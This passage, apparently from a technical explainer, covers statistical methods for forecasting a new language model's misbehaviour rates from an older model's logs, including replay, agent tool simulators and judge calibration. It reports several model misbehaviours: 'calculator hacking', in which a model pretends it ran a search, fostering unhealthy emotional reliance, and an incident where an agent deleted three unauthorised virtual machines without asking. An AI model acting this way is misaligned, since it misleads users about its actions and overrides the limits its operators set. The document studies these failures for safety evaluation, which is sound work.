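The ratio is the product of the importance weights of all the earlier replies. At the first turn there are no earlier replies, so it equals 1, and replay needs no correction. Every later turn adds a factor. (Sampling messages instead of conversations, as OpenAI does, also multiplies every ratio by one constant: the old average number of messages per conversation divided by the new one.)

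These products spread out as quickly as the weights on long replies do. At 0.05 nats per token, each 400-token reply adds 20 nats, so the average log ratio in the new model's conversations is 20 at the second turn and 40 at the third. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) reports the same instability in training agents over many turns. In one failed run, the ratios varied widely even on formatting tokens that mattered little to the model's reasoning.

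Replay can still be accurate despite this mismatch, because its error depends only on the covariance between the ratio and $m(x)$, the new model's chance of misbehaving. Differences in wording cause no error unless they also change what the new model does next. If $m(x)$ depends only on some summary of the prefix, such as whether the assistant has already complied with a risky request, then only the distribution of that summary has to match between old and new traffic.

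Over a long conversation, an old and a new model's histories can diverge even if each turn is summarised only by whether the model used a tool. In Ozolcer and Bae's health-coach pilot, the coach used a tool on 70% of turns 5 to 10 but on only 26% of turns from the fifteenth onwards. If each late turn independently had a 26% chance of involving a tool, about 1 in 800 runs of five late turns would use tools throughout, whereas every such run would do so with a coach that always used a tool.

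The assumption about users can also fail. OpenAI names users adapting to a new model's abilities as a major concern for the method. Someone who knows the assistant is newer may check its answers less, or may give it a whole task after one good reply instead of a small piece. Their second message then changes even if the first reply is identical.

### A request the old model usually refused

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 conversations that open with the same type of risky request, the old model complies 1% of the time and the new model would comply 40% of the time. Users send a harmful follow-up after half of the compliances and never after a refusal. The old logs contain 100 compliances and 50 harmful follow-ups, so 0.5% of the conversations include one. The new model would comply 4,000 times and receive 2,000 harmful follow-ups, or 20% of the conversations.

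Replay measures the first step correctly because it regenerates the replies to all 10,000 opening requests and shows that the new model complies with 4,000 of them. But the logs contain only 50 follow-ups to replay, one-fortieth of the number that deployment would produce. If the new model gives a harmful answer to 10% of follow-ups, replay will find about 5 harmful answers, while deployment would produce 200.

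The developer could correct the estimate here. In replays of the opening requests, the new model complies 40 times as often as the old one did, so each follow-up should count 40 times. This gives the right answer on average, but with only 5 harmful answers found, the 95% interval for the corrected count runs from about 65 to 470. The correction also assumes that the old model's 100 compliances resemble the new model's 4,000, both in content and in what they prompt users to ask.

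If the old model never complied with a type of request, the logs contain no follow-ups to compliant answers, so there is nothing to weight. The dosage questions in the running example have this problem. Replaying them through the new model supplies the missing answers, but no logged user received those answers, so the logs don't show what users would have asked next. Replaying more of the old traffic wouldn't help, because it would only produce more first answers.

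### Separating prefix error from environment error

Williams and colleagues measured how much the change of prefixes mattered for GPT-5.4. Once the model was in use, they could replay it on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's, which allowed three comparisons:

| Rates compared | What the gap measures |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own prefixes, against real GPT-5.4 traffic | Environment error |
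| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's prefixes, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own | Prefix error |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's prefixes, against real GPT-5.4 traffic | Full forecast error |

The full error is the product of the other two:

$$\frac{\hat r(\text{5.4 on 5.2})}{r_{\text{real}}(\text{5.4})} = \frac{\hat r(\text{5.4 on 5.2})}{\hat r(\text{5.4 on 5.4})} \times \frac{\hat r(\text{5.4 on 5.4})}{r_{\text{real}}(\text{5.4})}$$

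The two can cancel. If old prefixes halve a rate and an unrealistic environment doubles it, the forecast will look perfect.

Environment error was the main source of error in the largest misses, which somewhat surprised the researchers. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. They find this encouraging because it is easier to improve a simulation than to predict what users will ask.

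The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so replay predicted a steep fall when the rate actually more than tripled. If old prefixes account for a factor of at most 2.5, the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors came mainly from a sampling pipeline that differed from the real product's, which they have since fixed.

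The figure of 2.5 comes from only one release and two closely related models. Both sides of the prefix comparison also ran in the imperfect environment. If that environment suppressed calculator hacking almost completely, comparing two suppressed rates would reveal little about how the prefixes affect it in the real product. The figure also describes whole categories averaged over all traffic, including first messages, where the ratio is 1, so the fortyfold error in the example could occur within a category whose overall rate was nearly right.

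A factor of 2.5 is also large compared with the changes a developer wants to detect. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000 responses. Replay had forecast 10.6, and GPT-5.2's rate had been 12.6. Old prefixes could explain most of that threefold miss while staying within the factor of 2.5. Reliance on an assistant tends to build up over many turns, so forecasts of it may be prone to this kind of error.

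### Drift from week to week

Prefixes also change for reasons unrelated to the new model. Williams and colleagues compared weekly misbehaviour rates within the first three deployments. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within a deployment than between deployments. The change of model mattered more only in the categories with the biggest swings. OpenAI also altered system prompts and other settings during these periods, so changes in users' questions explain only part of the variation.

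Nearly six weeks separate the last GPT-5.2 prefixes from the first GPT-5.4 traffic, so the prefix error in the decomposition includes both whatever changed in users' lives in the meantime and any effect of GPT-5.4's own replies on its conversations. The two would need different remedies. More recent prefixes reduce seasonal drift, and Williams and colleagues now think they should have used them, although a longer window covers more kinds of conversation. Recent prefixes don't remove the effect of the replies, because even a prefix logged the day before release contains the old model's replies.

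### Simulating more turns

A simulated user would let the new model write several turns, replacing those replies. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from this in preliminary experiments, but they published no figures, so the reason is unclear. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 may steer conversations in much the same way, leaving little error to remove. Or the simulated users may not have reacted as real people do, and errors from the environment could have hidden any gain.

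Elsewhere, OpenAI does use conversations that evolve with the model's replies. Its safety report on GPT-5.5 Instant describes tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes. The tests are meant to find problems that appear only over long exchanges. The simulated users are adversarial, and OpenAI cautions that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Such tests can reveal failures that occur later in a conversation, but they can't measure how often users will encounter them.

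### When one model inherits another's conversation

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from the same developer and were in service within months of each other. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a large, sudden change in what a model can do. Tests with less similar models give some idea of what could happen after such a change.

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 490 scenarios in which a simulated user's requirements change during a conversation. In one, a beginner's spreadsheet for tracking stock grows request by request into a large business system, and the user then asks for a plan to finish it within a couple of months. A good reply rejects the timetable. Models often recognise the growing scale but keep accommodating each request and end up writing the plan.

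To test whether one model's transcript can stand in for another's, the researchers chose cases where one model passed in its own live conversation and another failed. They then gave each model the other's entire transcript and had it write only the final reply, as in replay. Models that had failed on their own passed in 62.5% of cases when given a passing model's transcript, and models that had passed on their own failed in 60.4% of cases when given a failing model's transcript. When models reused their own transcripts, at most 3.6% of verdicts changed.

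These figures exaggerate the likely effect on a deployment forecast. Because the two models disagreed in every chosen case, any changed verdict had to match the one for the model that supplied the transcript. Some verdicts might also have flipped if the second model had held another live conversation, and reusing an old transcript doesn't test for that. Each scenario contains a trap that most real chats lack. Averages moved far less than individual verdicts. On 200 matched cases, models passed 32.5% when they answered only the last turn of a fixed history and 36.5% in live conversation.

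If inherited transcripts pull a new model towards its predecessor's behaviour, replay should understate how much behaviour changes between releases. OpenAI's published rates show no clear sign of this. Across the 27 changes in rates of disallowed content that it reports for three releases, the median change is a factor of about 1.5, both simulated and real. Replay did understate most of the large changes, but changes selected because they turned out large are more likely to be ones that the forecast understated.

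In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how an assistant's earlier replies affect its final answer. They took conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Padding the replacements to the length of the original replies made almost no difference, so the shorter history alone didn't explain the rise.

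Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations that had gone badly, replaced one reply at a time, and regenerated everything the assistant wrote after it. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations, although most individual replacements changed nothing. The 63.7% is partly due to trying about six replacements per conversation and to choosing conversations that had already failed. Still, the results suggest that using an old reply in place of the new model's usually does no harm, but occasionally does. The users' messages were kept fixed, so the estimates exclude any effect a new reply would have had by changing how the user reacted.

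Old transcripts represent a new model's conversations better when the model has little influence over where the conversation goes. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) compared scripted and live versions of six-turn conversations in which a model served as interpreter. The scores were generally close, with significant differences in only 4 of 12 comparisons, all favouring the live version. An interpreter has little influence because it passes on what other people have decided to say, but an assistant's answer often determines the user's next question.

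### Models that notice the change of author

A new model might also recognise that it did not write the earlier replies. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that models, once trained as assistants, recognise and react to their own output. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed evidence on inserted text. The researchers chose questions of taste that a model always answered the same way, such as whether it preferred indie games or blockbusters, then inserted text arguing for the other choice as if the model had written it. When asked whether any of its earlier words came from elsewhere, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it had been placed, and never raised a false alarm.

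Models rarely mention inserted text unprompted. In a separate test on ordinary multi-turn conversations with one reply replaced, only two of the 14 models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, ever remarked on the replacement when told only to continue. But a model can depart from inserted text without remarking on it. When the inserted text was a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 went back to its own preference in 28% of cases while still accepting the reply as its own. Chen and colleagues found the opposite effect, so the direction of the error probably depends on the task. Inserted text may be less likely to change a firm preference than a judgement that depends on several earlier commitments.

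Superficial traces in a conversation can also affect a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that their evaluation software had inserted hidden tags into some stored messages, and removing the tags changed how often models disowned those messages. A pipeline that replays old conversations could leave similar traces.

OpenAI's reassuring result on test awareness came from replaying GPT-5.2's own conversations with a new final reply. Because all the earlier turns were in GPT-5.2's own style, the comparison could not show whether a new model notices its predecessor's style.

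### Agents and the state of the world

For a coding agent, the context includes files, running programs and the results of earlier tool calls. An agent may make hundreds of calls in one task, and each can change what later calls return. If the new model edits a different file than the old model did, the next test run can give a different result. Tool results therefore play the same part as user messages in the prefix formula, but the two models' conversations have far more turns in which to diverge.

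The ratio is also harder to measure for agents. *RTPO* (2026) points out that agents often act on a shortened or summarised history, while the later training step recalculates probabilities from the full one. The ratios are biased because they are calculated from a context the agent never saw. A developer who logs only the complete transcript would have the same problem.

Replaying an agent also requires something to answer its tool calls. Rebuilding every external service as it stood at the time may be impossible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very harms the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead have another language model write the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 as the new model and GPT-5.4 both as the old model and as the tool simulator. The simulator had four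 aids:

- the original session, so that an identical call can return an identical result, including a temporary failure;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands that need no outside access;
- a searchable database of tool calls and their results from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services, to find out what a request would probably have returned.

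To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 two continuations of the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the four aids, the judge wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### What the realism score leaves open

A score near 50% shows that one judge could not tell simulated sessions from real ones. The researchers had used that judge to improve the simulator's instructions over eight rounds, while also strengthening the judge. When OpenAI later simulated GPT-5.6 Sol and used Sol as the judge, it picked the simulated session over the real one 42% of the time. The later judge could therefore detect some difference, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the models and tasks had also changed.

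The simulator's results can be believable but wrong. It might report that a test passed when the real code would have failed it, and the judge would have no grounds to reject that result. Such errors can seriously distort a forecast of misbehaviour, because whether an agent cheats may depend on whether its honest attempt worked.

The aids help least where the new model departs most from the old one. The original session supplies exact answers while the new model makes the same calls, but Williams and colleagues note that it helps less once the new model takes a substantially different path. An average score can hide this weakness. If simulated sessions won half the time on 98% of tasks and a quarter of the time on the other 2%, the overall score would be 49.5%. Serious misbehaviour is rare enough to fall mostly within such a small share of tasks.

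A single tool result can greatly change what an agent does, as in one incident from OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, it chose three other machines without asking, stopped their running processes and force-removed working files, possibly destroying unsaved work. If a simulator had reported the three named machines as present, Sol would have had no reason to choose others.

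In ordinary chat traffic, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. A reply in the forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues attributes the difference to tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last looked at it, which make models suspicious in real use. A replay without tool simulation may contain fewer of these surprises, in which case the lower rate would be a sign that the replay is less realistic.

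Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more direct check than asking a judge. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, it found the simulated rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. But this is the easiest case for the simulator, because the original session is most useful when the same model repeats its own work.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took the prefixes from its employees' use of both GPT-5.5 and a nearly finished version of Sol. Some prefixes therefore included Sol's own earlier actions and the resulting state, which GPT-5.5's logs could not contain. This reduces the mismatch for the kinds of work that OpenAI's employees do, but it required putting Sol into real use before it was finished.

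## Carrying human judgements over to the new model's responses

Pharmacists may have rated several thousand of the old model's answers, or the logs may record which users came to harm. Replay produces the new model's replies but doesn't provide these labels for them.

A judge can connect the two sets because it can score both old and new replies. The developer can learn what mistakes the judge makes by comparing its scores with the labels on the old replies. The overlap condition now applies to those mistakes, so what the developer learns about them from old replies must also hold for new ones.

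### Three ways to use a judge

Let $g(x,a)$ be the judge's estimate of the label for response $a$ in context $x$. The developer has $n$ labelled old replies $(x_i, a_i, y_i)$ and $N$ unlabelled new ones $(\tilde x_j, \tilde a_j)$. The *direct method* averages the judge's scores on the new replies:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(\tilde x_j, \tilde a_j)$$

*Prediction-powered inference* adds the judge's average error on the labelled old replies:

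$$\hat V_{\text{PPI}} = \hat V_{\text{DM}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - g(x_i,a_i)\big)$$

The doubly robust version multiplies each of those errors by the reply's importance weight:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V_{\text{DM}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(y_i - g(x_i,a_i)\big)$$

The judge's error, $r(x,a)$, is the true mean label minus the judge's score. The direct method is right on average if the error averages zero over the new replies. Prediction-powered inference requires the error to have the same average on old and new replies. Otherwise, its bias is $E_{\text{old}}[r] - E_{\text{new}}[r]$, and more labels on the old model's replies won't reduce it. The doubly robust version is right if overlap holds and the weights are correct, or if the judge is right about every kind of reply.

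In the running example, suppose again that 2% of the new dosage answers are bad, for a true rate of 0.31%. The judge wrongly flags an extra 1 in 1,000 replies to general questions and misses half of the bad dosage answers, but makes no mistakes on refusals. The direct method gives 0.36%. Prediction-powered inference removes the false alarms, because they also occur on old replies, but it cannot correct the misses, because there are no labelled dosage answers. Both it and the doubly robust version give 0.27%.

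*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) includes a version of its method for two different populations. The analyst must know the ratio between the two distributions, every input in the new population must have been possible in the old one, and the same input must have the same distribution of labels in both. For whole replies, that ratio is the importance weight, which is again unstable when replies are long.

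### Measuring overlap in meaning

A patient's health rarely depends on whether the model writes "take one tablet" or "one tablet should be enough". If only the meaning of a reply affects the outcome, an analyst can treat all wordings of the same advice as one action. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) gives a formal version of this idea. Each action has an *embedding* $e$, which can be as simple as a product's category. For text, it is usually a list of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. The overlap condition becomes

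$$p_{\text{new}}(e \mid x) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; p_{\text{old}}(e \mid x) > 0$$

and the weight becomes $p_{\text{new}}(e \mid x)/p_{\text{old}}(e \mid x)$. This condition is weaker than overlap in actions, because two replies with no wording in common can share an embedding. For the weights to give the right answer, the action must affect the outcome only through its embedding.

Overlap in meaning doesn't help with the dosage questions in the running example, though, because a refusal and an answer mean different things. An embedding that treated them as the same would hide the difference the developer wants to measure.

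Taufiq, Doucet and colleagues (2023), in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, go a step further and weight each record by its outcome alone:

$$\hat V_{\text{MR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,y_i, \qquad w(y) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

They motivate the estimator with a case where the action has no effect on the outcome. The plain average of the old outcomes is then the right estimate for any new policy, and importance weights only add noise. They prove that, if the analyst knows the weights exactly, the estimator's variance is never higher than that of plain weighting. Its variance is also never higher than that of embedding weights when those are valid, though it can do worse than a doubly robust estimate.

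But nobody has seen the new model's outcomes, so the analyst must estimate $w(y)$. Taufiq and colleagues show that $w(y)$ equals the average importance weight among logged records with outcome $y$, and they estimate it by regressing those weights on $y$. The method therefore still assumes full overlap between the policies.

The method has no advantage over plain weighting when the outcome is yes-or-no. Leaving the dosage answers aside, half of the bad outcomes in the running example have a weight of 0.625 and half have 2.5, so their average weight, $w(1)$, is about 1.56. This equals the new model's rate of bad outcomes, 0.23%, divided by the old model's, 0.147%. Anyone who knew $w(1)$ would already know the new model's rate, and estimating $w(1)$ from the same log gives exactly the plain-weighting estimate. The method may help more when outcomes take many values and the regression can smooth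 across them.

### Matching old and new replies

*OTROPE* uses embeddings to decide which of the judge's past errors are relevant to the new replies. It places every prompt and reply, old and new, as a point in the embedding space. It then chooses weights for the labelled old points, none negative and adding up to 1, so that the weighted old points lie as close as possible to the new ones. The measure of closeness comes from optimal transport: it is the least total distance over which weight has to move to turn one set of points into the other. The estimate is

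$$\hat V_{\text{OT}} = \hat V_{\text{DM}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^{*}\,\big(y_i - g(x_i,a_i)\big)$$

where $w_i^{*}$ are the chosen weights. No token probabilities are necessary, so the method works with models that a developer can reach only through an interface.

Since the old weights are free to vary, in the optimal solution each new reply takes its correction from the nearest labelled old reply. The software smooths this so that several nearby replies contribute. There is always a nearest reply, however far away. A new dosage answer would probably take its correction from a refusal of a similar question. The weights always add up to 1, so the mean-weight check can't detect that a new reply has no close match among the old ones.

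The proof that the estimate converges to the truth needs two assumptions. Every region of the embedding space where new replies can fall must be one where old replies can also fall. The judge's error must also depend only on a reply's position in that space and change smoothly with it:

$$|r(u) - r(v)| \le K\,\lVert u - v\rVert$$

for some constant $K$ and any two positions $u$ and $v$. Convergence may be slow. On the benchmarks in *OTROPE*, the embeddings vary in about 24 to 29 effective dimensions. In 24 dimensions, halving the part of the error bound that depends on old labels would take about 17 million times as many of them. Actual errors can shrink faster than the bound, especially if the judge is good and leaves little to correct.

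The main simulation represents each prompt by one number and each reply by five. The new replies are shifted from the old ones along a single direction, the only feature of a reply that affects the outcome. Each unit of shift raises the true average outcome by about 2. The judge's scores do not depend on the reply. The table gives average errors over 200 runs, each with 1,000 labelled old replies and 2,000 new ones.

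| Shift | Prediction-powered inference | Doubly robust | Transport matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 4.01 | 6.42 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 5.99 | 8.23 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 9.46 | 11.45 | 6.21 |

Because the judge's scores don't depend on the reply, prediction-powered inference returned the old model's average, and its error was about the size of the true change. Transport matching removed 88% of that error at a shift of 1 but only 34% at a shift of 5, where few old replies lie near the new ones. The doubly robust estimate at a shift of 5 was almost the same in every run because nearly all the weights were zero, which left very little correction. Its spread was misleading, since it was the smallest of the three even though the estimate was the worst.

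The simulation also favours transport matching by using an embedding that consists of the prompt and the reply's position along exactly the direction that affects the outcome. With real text, nobody knows that direction. In a separate simulation where only the spread of the replies changed, prediction-powered inference did slightly better than transport matching.

The tests on real data use human preferences. On Chatbot Arena, the labelled replies came from an early open model, Koala 13B, and the task was to estimate how often GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo would beat a pool of other models. On RewardBench 2, a collection of model replies with preference labels, the labelled replies came from three open models and the target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, alone or mixed with human writing. Five small models acted as the judge by voting. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the win rate.

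| New model | True win rate | Prediction-powered inference | Doubly robust | Transport matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.755 | 0.124 | 0.130 | 0.029 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.607 | 0.108 | 0.093 | 0.013 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.843 | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.088 |
| Claude and human mix | 0.870 | 0.097 | 0.123 | 0.066 |

These are good results for Arena, where the old model was far weaker than the new ones. DeepSeek-V3.1, a larger model used alone as the judge, was off by 0.15 to 0.23 across the four targets. PPI++, a variant of prediction-powered inference that shrinks the judge's contribution to reduce variance, missed GPT-4's win rate by 0.365. Its formula assumes that old and new replies come from the same distribution, so shrinking the judge's contribution pulls the estimate towards the old model's average.

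But the advantage depends heavily on the settings. When the researchers compressed the embeddings to 64 dimensions instead of 128, the error for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0.013 to 0.106. They regard the method as robust because its error was still the lowest, but it was only slightly below the 0.108 of prediction-powered inference. A developer with no labels for the new model would have no direct way to tell which setting to trust.

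To check overlap, the researchers divided each new reply's distance to the nearest old reply by its distance to the nearest other new reply. The ratio was 0.98 on Arena and 5.7 to 5.9 on RewardBench 2, which is consistent with the larger errors there. But new replies were only about a tenth further from old ones on RewardBench 2 than on Arena. The ratio was high mainly because the new replies were very close to each other, perhaps because the same reply appeared in several comparisons. A ratio near 1 can also occur when all the replies are far apart. The ratio is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure whether the nearest old reply is similar enough for the same correction to apply.

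### When one detail changes the label

Suppose an old answer recommends a safe 5 milligrams of a drug, and an otherwise identical new answer recommends 50, which could kill. Their embeddings will probably be close. If the judge detects the difference and scores the answers accordingly, there is little error to correct. But if it passes both, the correction carried over from the old answer will wrongly support passing the new one. Without a reliable judge, matching works only if answers with similar embeddings deserve similar labels.

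*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested how well embeddings capture such details by auditing software that compares embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. One test changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and the similarity was still 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. The software missed all 56 changes that altered the meaning, and its scores were least informative for changed quantities and for "must" weakened to "should".

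The test sets were small, and some embedding models did much better. When Frias held the amount of shared wording constant, the two strongest could usually tell a reversal from a paraphrase. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also reports significant gains on negation tests after further training on synthetic examples. But the amount of shared wording varies in ordinary text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a long sentence about grants in which adding the words "very well" lowers the similarity to 0.96, while a negation leaves it at 0.98.

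Sorting replies into categories is an alternative to measuring distances. In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) learn a small set of codes that stand for broad strategies in logged messages. Their method chooses the best code for each context, then samples from the old system until it produces a message with that code. On a benchmark with simulated user responses, this raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236.

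The codes make overlap more plausible, but the researchers still have to assume that, in each context, any code the new policy uses had at least some minimum probability under the old system. Their training objective encourages this but doesn't guarantee it. They also assume consistency and unconfoundedness, which reweighting also requires.

Sampling from the old system also keeps the mix of messages within each code unchanged. A developer who replaces the model changes that mix, which adds a term to the value:

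$$V(\text{new}) = V_{\text{codes}} + E_x\sum_{c}\pi_{\text{new}}(c \mid x)\Big(E_{\text{new}}[\mu(x,A) \mid x,c] - E_{\text{old}}[\mu(x,A) \mid x,c]\Big)$$

Here $V_{\text{codes}}$ is the value if the messages within each code stay as they were under the old model. The rest is the difference between the two models' messages with the same code. If the new model writes messages the old one could never have written, the logs don't determine this difference. For example, both models might give answers with the code "states a dose", with only the new one suggesting doubling it for severe pain. Broader codes make overlap easier but leave more room for such differences.

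### Calibrating the judge and auditing it

Labelling a few of the new model's own replies is a more direct test of whether the judge's errors carry over. This step is central to Landesberg and Narayan's method, Causal Judge Evaluation. A cheap judge first scores every reply. The analyst then buys better labels for a small share of the old model's replies and uses them to fit a curve that converts the judge's score into an expected label. The curve never falls as the score rises, and its average matches the average label. A fuller version also adjusts for reply length, because judges often favour longer replies.

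The analyst then applies the curve to the new model's replies and averages the results. Before reporting that average, the analyst collects 50 to 200 labels on the new model's replies and tests whether the calibrated scores are right on average. If they aren't, the analyst refits the curve with labels on the new model's replies or declines to report a level.

With the length adjustment, this was the best estimator in the benchmark, ordering 94.4% of policy pairs the same way as GPT-5's scores. Raw judge scores gave the same order as GPT-5 for 90.9% of pairs, so calibration improved rankings only modestly. It improved the estimated values themselves much more, reducing the typical error from 0.083 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual 95% intervals around the raw scores never contained the true value, while intervals that accounted for uncertainty in the calibration curve contained it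 about 95% of the time.

Of the four new policies in the benchmark, only the one instructed to confuse and mislead users failed the audit. The calibrated judge overrated its replies by 0.31 on average. This made the policy's estimated level invalid but didn't affect the ranking, since the policy still came last.

Suppose individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 labels, the average error is then uncertain by about 0.02, so the audit would easily catch an error of 0.31 but would miss an error of 0.03 about two times in three. Rare harms are even harder to catch. If 0.31% of replies are bad, a sample of 200 will contain none of them 54% of the time. Passing the audit therefore rules out only large average errors. The audit also has to use the kind of label the developer cares about, so before release it can check pharmacists' ratings but not user outcomes.

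Auditing each model separately makes sense because a judge's errors depend on which model it is judging. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both gave the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B scores more than a point below the average judge's, but scored each other less harshly. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the bias towards longer answers varies between model families, so a correction for one provider may not suit another. Landesberg and Narayan found that GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 0.065 on average.

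An older correction, which comes from medical testing, makes a different assumption about what carries over. Let $p$ be the share of replies the judge passes, $q_1$ the share of good replies it passes, and $q_0$ the share of bad replies it rejects. The estimated share of good replies is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this older correction for judges whose error rates on good and on bad replies each stay the same. A new model can then produce more good replies than the old one without biasing the estimate. The same change can bias a fitted curve, because the meaning of a given score depends on how common good replies are. When Landesberg and Narayan changed the share of positive labels in the calibration data from about 51% to 30% or 70%, the fitted curve's estimates were off by 0.14, while the older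 correction stayed within 0.007. Without this change, the curve was more accurate.

But a judge's error rates often change between the models it judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it judged Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when it judged Gemma 3 12B. The correction divides by $J$, so a small mismatch in error rates can cause a large error in the estimate. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, reusing one model's error rates for the other produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

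### Errors that cancel between groups

A judge can pass an audit that checks only its average estimate and still be wrong about every group of users. Suppose 80% of dosage questions come from healthy adults and 20% from people with kidney disease, who need lower doses of some drugs. The calibrated judge estimates that 5% of the new model's answers to each group are unsafe.

| Group | Share of questions | Judge's estimate | True rate |
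|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| People with kidney disease | 20% | 5% | 9% |
| Everyone | 100% | 5% | 5% |

The judge is too strict about answers to healthy adults and misses nearly half of the unsafe answers to people with kidney disease. Because the first group is four times as large, the errors cancel exactly, and the audit would find no average error however many labels it used. If the mix of users changed, the errors would no longer cancel. For example, if people with kidney disease asked 40% of the questions, the true rate of unsafe answers would be 6%, but the judge would still report 5%.

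Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that their test can't rule out such errors, and suggest also checking the judge separately in ten bands of its score. This would catch a judge that scores responses too high at one end of the scale and too low at the other. It could easily miss the problem here, because the judge gives both groups the same scores, so the errors can cancel within each band.

They also recommend auditing groups separately where fairness is a concern, which would work if the developer knew which users had kidney disease. An audit of 200 randomly chosen answers would include about 40 to those users. About 3 or 4 of these would be unsafe, compared with the 2 predicted by the judge, and a gap that small could easily be chance. Reliably detecting the difference between 5% and 9% would take about 280 labelled answers to users with kidney disease.

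*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge for many groups at once, including some that nobody specified in advance. Its guarantee covers groups whose errors show up in an available representation of the data, such as an embedding of the conversation. If users with kidney disease don't mention it and nothing else they write reveals it, the adjustment can't separate their conversations from everyone else's.

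## Limiting the claim to covered traffic, or giving bounds

The estimates so far all fill the empty cell with a zero, a prediction or a judge's score. A developer can instead leave it empty and report either a rate for covered traffic only or a range for all traffic that allows for whatever the uncovered part might contain.

### Trimming and overlap weights

Trimming means dropping the cases where one of the options is too rare to study. In *Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009) worked out which cases to keep to estimate the difference between two treatments as precisely as possible. For a wide range of data, the rule of thumb of keeping only people whose propensity is between 0.1 and 0.9 works nearly as well.

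Dropping data can make an estimate more precise, as Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) explain in *Moving the Goalposts*, an earlier paper on the same problem. In a group of $N$ people with propensity $e$, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to $1/(N e(1-e))$. Suppose a study has 1,000 men, half of whom took the treatment, and 1,000 women, ten of whom took it. The estimate for everyone then has 6.6 times the variance of the estimate for men alone. Leaving out the women makes the estimate much more precise, but it then applies only to men.

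The optimal trimming rule dropped 2,363 of the 2,675 people in a well-known set of job-training records. Crump and colleagues say that they have no special interest in the people who remain, and that they may be giving up some relevance to the original population for a more reliable estimate. They think this is worthwhile when the aim is to learn whether a treatment harms at least some group. If a developer finds harm in the covered traffic, that finding is real, but finding no harm there gives no evidence about the traffic that was dropped.

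Only the lower cutoff matters when a developer evaluates a single model. The developer keeps the contexts in which the old model has at least a 10% chance of giving each response the new model might give. In the running example, general questions pass, with propensities of 80% and 20%, and dosage questions fail. The trimmed estimate is that 0.25% of general questions end badly. This is correct for 92% of traffic, but it would be seriously misleading for the whole deployment if many dosage answers did harm.

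Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025) simulated this mistake in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*. They chose whichever cutoff gave the shortest confidence interval, as analysts often do. As overlap worsened, the intervals moved away from the true effect for the whole population.
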